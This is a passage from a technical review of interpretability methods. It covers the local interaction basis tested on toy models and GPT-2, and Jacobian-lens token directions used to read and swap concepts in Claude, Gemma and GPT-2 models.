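The rotation in step 4 should also make interactions sparse, so that each coordinate affects only a few coordinates in the next layer. For a single input, an SVD achieves this by making the Jacobian diagonal, if the axes of both layers can rotate freely. For a whole dataset, the step uses the SVD of the stacked Jacobians, a choice Bushnaq and colleagues call an unproved guess.

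The guess can fail even in a small example. Suppose the whitened activations have two dimensions and the next layer has one coordinate, which depends on the activations only along a unit vector a for half the inputs and only along another unit vector b for the rest, with a · b = 0.6. As in the earlier example of two overlapping neurons, the right singular vectors point along a + b and a − b, so the next layer depends on the coordinates along both of them for every input. If the activations were read along a and b instead, the next layer would depend on only one of the two readings for each input. LIB can't return this pair because a and b are not perpendicular in the whitened space.

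### Edges, ablations and modules

To see which coordinates interact, the team draws a graph with a node for each coordinate and an edge between each pair in neighbouring layers. If F is the function from one layer to the next, the contribution of coordinate j to coordinate i for an input with activations f is

A_ij = f_j × ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j at z = αf) dα.

This method, called integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to f and multiplies the average by f_j. The contributions add up to F_i(f) − F_i(0). For example, if F = z₁z₂ and f = (2, 3), the derivative with respect to z₁ at the point αf is 3α. This averages 1.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the first coordinate contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second also contributes 3, and the total is the output, 6. Using only the derivative at f would give 6 for each coordinate and a total of 12.

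The size of an edge is the root mean square of its contributions over the dataset, so positive and negative contributions do not cancel. With ReLU the derivative is constant along the line, so one evaluation is enough. The team also uses a single evaluation as an approximation for GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2's MLPs.

They then test how many edges a network needs. To remove the edge from j to i, they compute the next layer with coordinate j set to zero and keep only the result for coordinate i. The next layer's other coordinates keep their normal values, and the rest of the network runs from there. They remove the smallest edges first and search for the largest number they can remove before performance falls below a threshold. If an edge's size is a poor guide to its importance, this procedure overestimates how many edges the network needs.

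| Model | Size | Networks | Threshold for removing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One block, stream of 128 dimensions | 5 | Accuracy above 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Two hidden layers of 60 neurons | 5 | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points |
| TinyStories-1M | 8 blocks, stream of 64 dimensions | 1 | Loss increase below 0.1 |
| GPT-2-small | 12 blocks, stream of 768 dimensions | 1 | Loss increase below 0.1 |

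Finally, the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in graphs, sorts the nodes into modules. It looks for groups with more internal edge weight than one would expect from their nodes' total edge weights. The weight of an edge is log(E/ε), where E is the edge's size and ε is the size of the smallest edge needed to preserve performance. Ideally, one would count the nodes that must be removed to disconnect two modules, but that takes too long to compute.

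### Modular addition

In the first task, a transformer receives two numbers x and y from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder of x + y after division by 113. The team trained five networks from different random seeds on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. All five reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Earlier research had found that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine them into terms like cos(2πk(x + y)/113), where k is a frequency. A good basis should therefore give each coordinate a single frequency.

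LIB did better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. In the layer just before the unembedding, PCA had many coordinates with no effect on the output, while LIB had none of note. This is unsurprising, since a linear map follows directly and PCA doesn't account for it. The residual stream between the attention layer and the MLP is a harder case. There the team looked for coordinates with incoming edges but no outgoing ones among the first 25 in each network, and reported about 14 for PCA and 3 for LIB across the five networks. (The PCA coordinates they list add up to 15.)

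The order of the coordinates partly explains this gap. PCA sorts them by variance, so an unused direction with high variance appears near the top. LIB sorts them by importance to the next layer, so the same direction would fall near the bottom, probably outside the first 25. The count confirms that LIB ranks directions as intended, but doesn't show that the top coordinates are better units.

As a more independent test, Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether each coordinate represents one frequency. They counted how many of the top ten coordinates in each of three layers had more than 90% of their variance in a single wave.

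| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB has a higher total, 74 against 68, but only because of seed 4. PCA leads 63 to 61 over the other four networks. The task also suits both methods unusually well, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all pairs of x and y, and PCA and LIB always return uncorrelated coordinates.

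The results for edges were also mixed. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in three and more in two. In the network with the simplest graph, the modules mostly separated the main frequencies (49, 38 and 36), but the team chose this example from the five and adjusted the clustering resolution to get this separation. The modules in the other networks were less distinct.

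### The global version

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the global version on the network with the simplest graph. The resulting graph needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB. The coordinates were also very similar, and the team preferred LIB because it takes less compute.

The match across the MLP is expected. Only the linear unembedding comes after the MLP, so B is the same for every input and the two versions use the same sensitivity matrix. They can differ only in the basis for the first layer, before attention, which could account for the gap between 131 and 133. A network with one block is therefore a weak test of whether looking only one layer ahead loses anything. TinyStories-1M, which has eight blocks, is a better test, and the team reports similar results for both versions there too.

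### Image classification

The team trained five networks, each with two hidden layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks classified 46.6% to 48.4% of test images correctly. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches about 41%, and a basic convolutional network can reach 87%, so the five networks had probably learned little beyond simple cues such as colour and brightness.

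LIB gave its clearest improvement here, needing fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers and for every seed. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

The graph also contained a path of thick edges through coordinates that separated animals from vehicles. The team measured this separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle. A single LIB coordinate in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the sum of the network's output probabilities for the animal classes. LIB found one such direction in every layer, including the input pixels, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. At the output, LIB uses the PCA axes, so its advantage comes from the earlier layers.

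The group label explained only 54% of the variance along the LIB direction. To test whether the remaining variance served another purpose, the team replaced each image's value with the average for its true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

Because this correction gives the network part of the answer, we need to know how much that information alone would raise accuracy. The network assigned 88.2% of images to the right group. An image assigned to the wrong group is almost never classified correctly, so among images in the right group, the network classified about 47.6/88.2 = 54.0% correctly. If the correction moved every image into the right group and changed nothing else, accuracy should rise to about 54%. The measured result is very close to that, which suggests that later layers get the group from this direction and lose little when the remaining 46% of its variance is removed.

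LIB may not have found the only suitable direction. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict concepts from the activations of ordinary image classifiers. They then changed each activation vector as little as possible until the probe gave the true concept values, and ran the rest of the network. This also improved predictions on artificial data, animal photographs and CIFAR-10, without a basis derived from later layers. It did not help on chest X-rays, perhaps because those networks relied less on the labelled concepts. An improvement is therefore evidence that a network uses a concept, but many directions correlated with the concept might produce it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* adds that changing activations along a subspace can have the intended effect and still mislead researchers about how the model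 normally works. Applying the same correction along a probe direction and along the best PCA direction would show whether LIB's direction has any advantage.

### GPT-2-small and TinyStories-1M

For GPT-2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the principal components from 50,000 texts with about 51 million tokens. Jacobians take far more compute, so they used only 500 texts (512,000 tokens) for those, which took roughly 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. TinyStories-1M, a model with about a million parameters trained on simple stories, needs much less compute to run, so they computed its Jacobians on 50,000 texts with about 10 million tokens.

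The first four LIB directions in the middle of GPT-2-small were easy to interpret. A token's position in the text accounted for about 97% of their variance. One direction marked the first token, the second rose steadily with position, and the other two oscillated with position. PCA found almost the same four directions, so variance alone was enough to identify them.

Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. The team examined a random selection at the start of block 6, using texts from the top, bottom and middle of each direction's range. Direction 105 responded most to the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but it also responded to tokens that didn't fit. Direction 109's top tokens were largely the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with surnames beginning with H, and its bottom tokens included "cos". Neither the top theme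 nor the bottom one predicted which tokens fell in between.

Direction 109 shows the risk of labelling a direction from its extreme values. One product name that recurs in the dataset can fill the top of the list, leading readers to infer a theme that has little to do with the direction's usual values. Many of the token lists for GPT-2's singular vectors contained only top-scoring tokens, so readers could not have seen this problem from those lists.

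To the team, PCA directions looked much the same as those of the local interaction basis, so they concluded that the second rotation had not helped. They judged the directions themselves and did not report how many passed, so the comparison could miss a small difference, but it does rule out the large improvement they had hoped for.

The interactions were also hard to interpret. Most coordinates connected one to one through layer normalisation. The exception was the variance feature, which the first-token direction influenced most. The first two positional directions connected to most of the outputs across attention, which fits the fact that token order is important there. The remaining edges across attention and MLPs were dense, and the team found no modules among them.

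In both bases, they could remove 80% to 95% of GPT-2-small's edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a fairly large increase. LIB did slightly better in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy, and when they announced the work they reported no gain for GPT-2-small. Two layers of 768 coordinates have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so even removing 95% would leave nearly 30,000, compared with 25 in the image classifier.

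For TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across every attention layer and MLP. The team suggests that LIB may work better on smaller models, or that the larger sample of Jacobians may have given a better basis. The second explanation is plausible because the TinyStories calculation used about 20 times as many tokens as the GPT-2-small one, for a residual stream one twelfth as wide. Sampling errors in M matter most when λ's are nearly equal, and GPT-2-small has far more λ's to distinguish.

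Recomputing the TinyStories basis from fewer texts would help separate the two explanations, but the team did not report doing this. They also decided against using more data for GPT-2-small, arguing that even if it let them remove 90% of the edges instead of 80%, the graph would still be too dense for the analysis they wanted.

### Possible reasons for the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB is promising for toy models but does not achieve its aim in language models. They suspect the cause is LIB's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. In support, they mention their subjective impression that sparse autoencoders, which allow more features, gave directions that were easier to interpret. This fits their explanation, but LIB makes other assumptions that could also be wrong.

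One assumption of LIB is that features are uncorrelated. Whitening removes all correlation between coordinates, and the later steps only rotate and rescale them, so LIB coordinates are uncorrelated over the dataset. Features of real text are often correlated. For example, French text probably mentions Paris more often than English text does. If a layer had two dimensions and stored exactly these two features, there would be no superposition, but LIB would still return mixtures of the two. We therefore can't tell from the failure on language models whether the layers hold too many features or merely correlated ones. Modular addition could not reveal this weakness because its waves are uncorrelated.

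A reader of the announcement suggested that saturated attention might be responsible. When one source receives nearly all of a head's attention, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, although a large one might matter a great deal. With two sources and an attention weight of p on the first, the derivative of p with respect to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A Jacobian at that point would make the head look insensitive. A respondent doubted this explanation because gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, and again favoured overcomplete representations (more features than dimensions). The path results weaken the saturation explanation, but the respondent gave no figures.

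Recent evidence suggests that the choice of layer and the method for measuring edges also matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept only the units that seemed most important and set the others to their averages. With a newer attribution method, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits of neurons were as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Circuits made from the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs needed about 100 times as many units. Integrated gradients also gave larger circuits than the newer method.

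LIB's layers in GPT-2-small did not include the MLP neurons. The graph treated each MLP as a single step from its input to the residual stream after it, so it could not show sparse structure inside the MLP. Ranking edges by a version of integrated gradients may also have made both the LIB and PCA graphs look denser than necessary. The ranking can't explain why LIB's directions were no easier to interpret than PCA's, since the directions don't depend on the edges.

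The result from Arora and colleagues doesn't refute the original diagnosis either. MLP neurons are an ordinary basis for the MLP's activations, but they outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so the stream may still carry more features than it has dimensions. Their main comparison also tested one grammatical task, whereas the LIB graph had to preserve predictions on all kinds of text.

Allowing more features may not make the interactions sparse. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that there is no particular reason to expect dictionaries trained for sparse activation to interact sparsely, and that a larger dictionary creates more possible connections even when the underlying layer is simple. Superposition could therefore explain why LIB's directions lacked a clear meaning, but accounting for it might not simplify the graph.

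Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the team worked, called the results mostly negative in a review of its first year and concluded that the project had moved to large models before the team was certain enough about toy ones. The modular addition results support this judgement, because LIB showed no consistent advantage in separating frequencies even though the researchers knew what the right features were.

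After this failure, the group still saw a use for later layers. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), also from Apollo, describes an MLP that uses ten neurons to approximate x². The next layer reads a single combination of them, with weights w. This combination can't be identified from the activations alone, but it can be from the Jacobian, which equals wᵀ for every input. M is then wwᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so LIB would keep one coordinate, with w as its reading direction. The essay lists joint PCA of activations and gradients among the methods that use the right kind of information, but expresses doubt that the basic version of any public technique solves all the problems it describes.

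Members of the team then turned from activations to weights, first in toy networks and later in a language model with 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the language model's weight matrices into simple pieces, which can outnumber the rows and columns of each matrix.

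## Directions from a Jacobian averaged over many texts

The local interaction basis averages JᵀJ, so a direction counts as important whenever later activations respond to it, even if the response differs from text to text. Averaging the Jacobian itself is stricter, because effects of opposite sign cancel. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses this averaged Jacobian to derive a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and tests those directions in Claude models. The singular vectors of the same matrix are another set of directions, but there is much less evidence about them.

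### Computing the average

Let h(t) be the residual stream at some layer and token position t. A small change to h(t) can affect the end of the network at the same position and, through attention, at every later one. Gurnee and colleagues average all of these effects:

J̄ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t).

This gives each layer one square matrix, with a row and a column for every dimension of the stream. They used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, drawn from a collection similar to pretraining data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, they measured the effects at the second-to-last layer instead, because the final layer sometimes added noise to the results.

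J̄ is simpler to compute than the sensitivity matrix M, for which Bushnaq and colleagues needed random signs. J̄ sums derivatives instead of products of derivatives, so a single backward pass covers every later position, and each text takes one pass per dimension of the stream.

The Jacobian for a single text mixes general effects with local ones, and averaging over many texts shrinks the local ones. Suppose that moving along a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every text, but raises the score of "eight" by 1 only in the one text out of fifty that asks about legs. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.02 for "eight". Averaging can also hide real effects. If a direction raises a score by 1 in half the texts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average effect is zero, even though later layers respond to it in every text.

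### One direction per token

The unembedding scores a token by taking the dot product of the final stream with a vector u. If h changes by δ, the token's score changes on average by

u · (J̄δ) = (J̄ᵀu) · δ.

The vector v = J̄ᵀu is the token's Jacobian lens vector. The lens vectors are the rows of W_U J̄, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can't form a basis.

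*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) multiplies u by the learned gains of the final normalisation before computing v. The SVD of GPT-2's W₁ needed the same correction.

To read an activation vector, Gurnee and colleagues compute

softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

and list the tokens with the highest values. Replacing J̄ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that sends the activations of a middle layer straight to the unembedding. The token lists for GPT-2's singular vectors took the same shortcut, and Manvi and Tajreen found such lists almost useless for early MLPs. With J̄, one no longer has to assume that later layers leave a vector unchanged, only that their average effect is a good guide.

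*J-Space* (2026), an explainer, compares the logit lens with J̄ in a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens produces words like "been" and "not" in the middle layers, and "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. With J̄, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in the next three layers, before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

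Each lens vector corresponds to a vocabulary token by definition, so its label is known in advance, unlike a singular vector's. A clear label is therefore not evidence that the network uses the vector. That evidence has to come from when the token appears in the readout and from experiments that change the activations.

Because the lens relies on the vocabulary, it also shows words that take several tokens as fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". To extend the method, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then built a vector for each word from the average activations at the end of its passages. These vectors identified unspoken multi-token concepts about as well as single-token concepts, while the lens did much worse on the multi-token ones. But the new vectors reflect correlation, and in early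 layers they sometimes showed the final answer instead of the steps leading to it.

### Sparse combinations and swaps

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so many different combinations of them give the same activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. In a two-dimensional layer with three lens vectors, allowing one at a time would give three rays from the origin, so the J-space is not a linear subspace. They use a search algorithm to find a combination close to the activation vector and treat the rest of the vector as lying outside the J-space.

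The main experiment swaps one concept for another. Put the lens vectors of the two concepts, v₁ and v₂, in the columns of a matrix V, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse. Then c = V⁺h contains the coefficients of the combination of v₁ and v₂ closest to h. Exchange the two coefficients to get c′, and replace h with

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, let v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 0). The dot products with h are 2 and 1.2, which makes both concepts look present. The pseudoinverse gives coefficients of 2 and 0, since h = 2v₁, and swapping them turns h into 2v₂ = (1.2, 1.6).

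### Reading and writing along the same vector

A lens vector is a reading direction, because its dot product with a change in the activation gives the effect on the token's score. The swap also uses it as a writing direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* sets out the usual justification, which is that among all changes of the same length, a change along the lens vector raises the token's average score the most.

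The direction v is steepest under a Euclidean metric, which treats a unit step along any axis as equally large. Suppose the activations have mean zero and G = diag(4, 1), so that a step of 2 along the first axis is as typical as a step of 1 along the second. If we compare changes that are equally large relative to this variation, the steepest direction is Gv instead. For v = (1, 1), Gv is (4, 1), which is 14 degrees from the first axis instead of 45. Rotating the stream's axes would not affect the choice between v and Gv, but stretching them would change which direction is steepest under the Euclidean metric.

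A theorem that Gurnee and colleagues use for their multi-token vectors also bears on this. Let g(h) be the probability that the model writes a certain word next. If the activations are Gaussian with covariance C, Stein's lemma gives

C × (average gradient of g) = average of g(h)(h − mean).

The right-hand side is proportional to the difference between the average activation that precedes the word and the overall average. The average gradient corresponds to the lens vector v, so this difference lies along Cv. Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the result suggests that the direction the network writes for a concept may differ from the concept's lens vector, even if adding the lens vector has the intended effect.

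### Changing an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must work out that the animal is a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the middle layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

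Swapping the vector for an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the vector for an answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the first swap doesn't change the answer directly, as it could if the "spider" vector contained a little of the "8" vector. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts this as evidence of a real intermediate step. His team repeated the main experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and found that swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts.

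The success rate also depends on the type of concept. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. The model may represent small numbers along other directions, or it may compute with them in another way.

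A successful swap shows that a direction matters, but many other directions might work equally well. For comparison, the researchers built a vector for each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this vector into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder.

| Part of the activations swapped | Answers changed as intended |
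|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part typically held 10% to 15% of the concept vector's variance, yet it was more than twice as effective as the remainder. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's influence came from later layers converting it back into J-space coordinates. In a similar experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category and then name it. The J-space part put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although both changes were the same size.

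These results strongly support choosing directions by their later effects, but they don't show that tokens identify the right axes. The split separates directions with a large average effect on the output from the rest, and any set of directions that the output is sensitive to should outperform the rest. Splitting the same concept vectors along the leading singular vectors of J̄ would show whether token directions work better than other directions with large effects.

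Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with two other ways of deriving a vector for each token: the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is a linear map trained to predict the model's output from a middle layer. On two-hop questions, deleting the lens vector for the hidden concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as deleting the vector from either alternative. The lens was also the best at listing the hidden concept in all six groups of prompts they tried.

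### What the directions leave out

In the middle layers, lens vectors explain at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. This figure is for about 25 lens vectors at a time, which is typically the point where adding another helped no more than adding a random direction.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the count of 25 overstates how many separate ideas the model holds, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. The comparison with theories of consciousness, which gives their paper its title, doesn't affect whether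 these are good directions.

Some of the remaining variance also affects the output. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The layers that predict the next Spanish word must therefore use information about the language from somewhere the swap doesn't affect.

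To wrap text at a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters are in a line. Number tokens were almost absent from the readout while it did this, and swapping them had no effect on where the line ended. They did appear when the model was asked about the line's length. Averaging may partly explain their absence, because a given character count makes a line break more likely in narrow text and less likely in wide text. The count's average effect on the line-break token could therefore be small even though the model relies on it.

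Deleting the ten most active lens vectors at each token had a similarly selective effect. Deleting them in the largest number of layers tested reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage. In a graph of one arithmetic calculation with lens vectors as nodes, most of the influence on the output passed through the unexplained remainder. Compared with LIB's dense graph for GPT-2-small, this one has few named nodes, but it is far from complete.

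### How strongly other weights use these directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested directions on the later weights themselves, by passing single unit vectors through the next layer's MLP and measuring the length of the output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions in which individual neurons of the preceding MLP write produced outputs about as long as random directions did. This measure is rough, since an MLP never receives a lone unit vector in practice.

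Another test compared each neuron's weights with a pool of equal numbers of lens vectors and weight directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. The closest match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle layers.

Some of this agreement follows from the definition of a lens vector. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the Jacobian of the next block is I + W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each neuron's activation function. If v₊ is the token's lens vector one layer later, then for a single text

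v = v₊ + W₁ᵀDW₂ᵀv₊.

The last term is a weighted sum of the rows of W₁, which are the reading directions of the next MLP's neurons. Averaging over texts changes only the weights in this sum. Lens vectors must therefore resemble these directions, at least to some extent.

This argument does not apply to earlier layers, because J̄ contains none of their weights. But lens vectors also overlapped with the previous MLP's writing directions much more than random vectors did, especially towards the end of the middle layers. This overlap is better evidence that the network both writes and reads along directions close to the lens vectors.

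Some features from a sparse autoencoder align with a small number of lens vectors. In the first of the middle layers, the most closely aligned of these features had an even higher MLP gain than the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens vectors only approximate the directions the network uses.

### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. No token stands out, and the lens vectors occupy only a small part of the stream. From about 38% of the way through, the readouts show clear concepts and the vectors spread over most of the available dimensions.

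There are two possible explanations. The early layers may hold little that the model could put into words, or J̄ may poorly summarize the many nonlinear layers that follow. To look for a change without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. The activations shifted gradually with the mixture in the early layers, but from about 38% of the network's depth onward they changed abruptly from one country's activations to the other's.

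So the network does change at about the depth where the readouts become clear. The experiment doesn't show whether earlier layers contain concepts the lens can't read, because an activation can change smoothly with its input and still encode a concept.

### The number of texts and the type of average

Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of texts from 1 to 1,000. With as few as ten texts, the lens already outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding hidden concepts and identifying directions with a causal effect. Adding more texts improved the results modestly. Nanda's replication used only 25 texts.

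Because a lens vector is v = J̄ᵀu, a small error in J̄ produces a proportionally small error in v, whereas it can change singular vectors with nearly equal gains by a lot. Good scores with ten texts don't prove that the lens vectors would stay the same if more texts were added, and adding texts of the same kind can't show how the vectors would differ for another kind. In Sonnet 4.5, restricting the collection of texts or leaving out certain tokens brought no meaningful improvement, but this is weaker evidence about how much the vectors depend on the texts than a direct comparison of the vectors would be.

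The researchers also tried several other definitions of the average:

- the median over texts instead of the mean
- effects on the final layer instead of the one before it
- attention patterns held fixed, so that a change could alter what a head copies but not where it attends
- effects at the current token only, or at later tokens only.

The paper reports fairly consistent results. Holding attention fixed sometimes increased the vectors' causal effect, and the mean with the second-to-last layer was slightly better at finding hidden concepts.

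Nanda concludes from the same results that most of the improvement came from counting effects on later tokens, because versions that measured effects only at the current token did little better than the logit lens. The paper's explanation is that J̄ corrects for changes in the coordinates between layers. Nanda thinks it matters more that J̄ picks out words the model might write at any later point, not just the next one. Gurnee and colleagues maintain that even the current-token version gives better readouts in some earlier layers, which the scores may not capture.

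### Singular vectors of the same matrix

An SVD takes a different set of directions from the same matrix:

W_U J̄ = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each b is a direction in the layer, and the matching a lists its effect on every token. The unit step with the largest average effect on all the scores together is b₁. The lens vector for token i is

σ₁a₁ᵢb₁ + σ₂a₂ᵢb₂ + …,

where a₁ᵢ is the i-th entry of a₁. Every lens vector is therefore a mixture of the b's. Conversely, the b's are the principal axes of the whole collection of lens vectors, if one doesn't subtract their mean. Because they are perpendicular, they can mix overlapping lens vectors, just as SVD mixed overlapping neurons.

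The b's aren't labeled with tokens, and b's with nearly equal gains can mix. A method that needs only the space they span, such as projecting activations onto the leading b's before training a sparse autoencoder, is less affected by this problem. The b's also depend heavily on how one measures the total size of a change in the output.

### Spurious directions from the final layer's gains

The main evidence on such directions in a large language model is an informal forum post about the base version of Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its author estimated that the analysis was about 30% complete, but the post revealed a mistake that would be easy to make with any of these methods.

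The author first took the SVD of J̄ alone, without the gains of the final normalisation or the unembedding. This measures a direction's effect by how far it moves the final residual stream. A few directions seemed to account for almost all of the effect, but adding them to the stream barely changed the model's output. Gemma's gains shrink some directions about 30 times more than others, so a large movement in the final stream may barely change the scores.

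For example, suppose J̄ = diag(30, 10) and the final gains are 1/30 and 1. The SVD of J̄ ranks the first axis above the second because its singular value is three times as large. After the gains are applied, a unit step along the first axis changes the result by 1 and a unit step along the second changes it by 10, so the ranking reverses.

Once the author included the gains and the unembedding, the layers fell into three groups by how similarly they affected the scores: an early block, a middle block starting around layer 25, and a very short block at the end. Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude. But the early block in Gemma also turned out to have a dubious source. Its leading directions very slightly raised the scores of a vast number of tokens, most of which never occurred in the author's sample of text.

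Adding up squared changes over the whole vocabulary gives too much weight to directions that slightly change the scores of many rare tokens. Raising the scores of 100,000 rare tokens by 0.01 each gives a sum of squares of 10, while raising the score of one plausible next word by 2 gives only 4. The first change would rank higher, although it would hardly affect what the model writes. The leading singular vectors of GPT-2's weights had a similar problem, since they mainly separated common tokens from rare ones.

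The author therefore switched to a measure based on KL divergence, which Bushnaq and colleagues had also suggested for the interaction basis. For a small change Δ in the scores, the divergence is about

½ × variance of Δ,

with each token weighted by its predicted probability. Tokens that the model would almost never write then count for almost nothing. Because a few extreme cases dominated the average divergence, the author used the standard deviation of Δ instead of the variance. An SVD can't maximise this quantity, so the author used numerical optimisation, which found nearly the same directions from three different starting points.

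The author concluded that the early block in Gemma was an artefact of the earlier measure, and suspected the same of the early block in Claude. Outsiders can't check this because Claude's weights are private. The suspicion is reasonable, since the similarity that Gurnee and colleagues computed between layers also gives rare and common tokens equal weight. This weighting doesn't affect their experiment with mixed country names, because they made its main measurement on the activations, without using the vocabulary.

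### Steering Gemma along the strongest directions

The post describes two directions from layer 30 in detail. Both come from the revised measure, so they are not strictly singular vectors. The author passed each one through J̄ and the unembedding to see which tokens it promoted, then added it to the residual stream while the model generated text.

One end of the strongest direction promoted British spellings, and its vector was similar to those of emotional words such as "splendid" and "regretted". The other end promoted business language. When the model continued a description of an English village, steering towards the British end produced a manor, its lords and a remark about great age, while steering towards the business end produced new homes, businesses and a growing economy. Steering a chat between two friends towards the business end produced a casual conversation between people who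 might live in a city, so the direction didn't simply make the text more formal.

The next direction had academic and legal language at one end. At the other it mixed children's words, such as "yummy" and "grandma", with "booze" and "creepy". Steering a tenancy agreement towards that end turned it into simple rules that a child might write.

People can describe both directions, but neither has a single clear meaning. The author suggests that they encode what sort of document the model is reading and what sort of world it describes. That would make sense for an averaged Jacobian, because the type of document affects word choice throughout a text and so tends to have a larger average effect than a fact about spiders, which matters in only a few places. SVD could also have combined several narrower features into one broad axis, as it seemed to do in GPT-2's weights.

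The examples show that these are effective writing directions. They are weaker evidence that each one functions as a unit in the model, because the author discussed only two directions, chose which continuations to show, and did not compare the directions with principal components or random mixtures of the leading directions. A blind comparison with these alternatives would be easy to run.

### Reviews and a failed test on GPT-2

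Anthropic invited outside researchers, including Nanda, to comment on the lens paper. Nanda was convinced that models store intermediate results along consistent directions and that the lens gives useful access to them. But he regards the lens vectors as an approximation, doesn't consider them canonical, and expects them to miss some concepts and produce false positives. He also warns that errors in the vectors probably matter more when researchers change activations than when they read them. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, has released lenses for 36 open models and found that swaps in the smaller models easily push the activations too far.

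Another forum post reported that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on two of the smallest models. Its author measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens was better in all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2-medium, where the two nearly tied in the remaining layer. In the smaller model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

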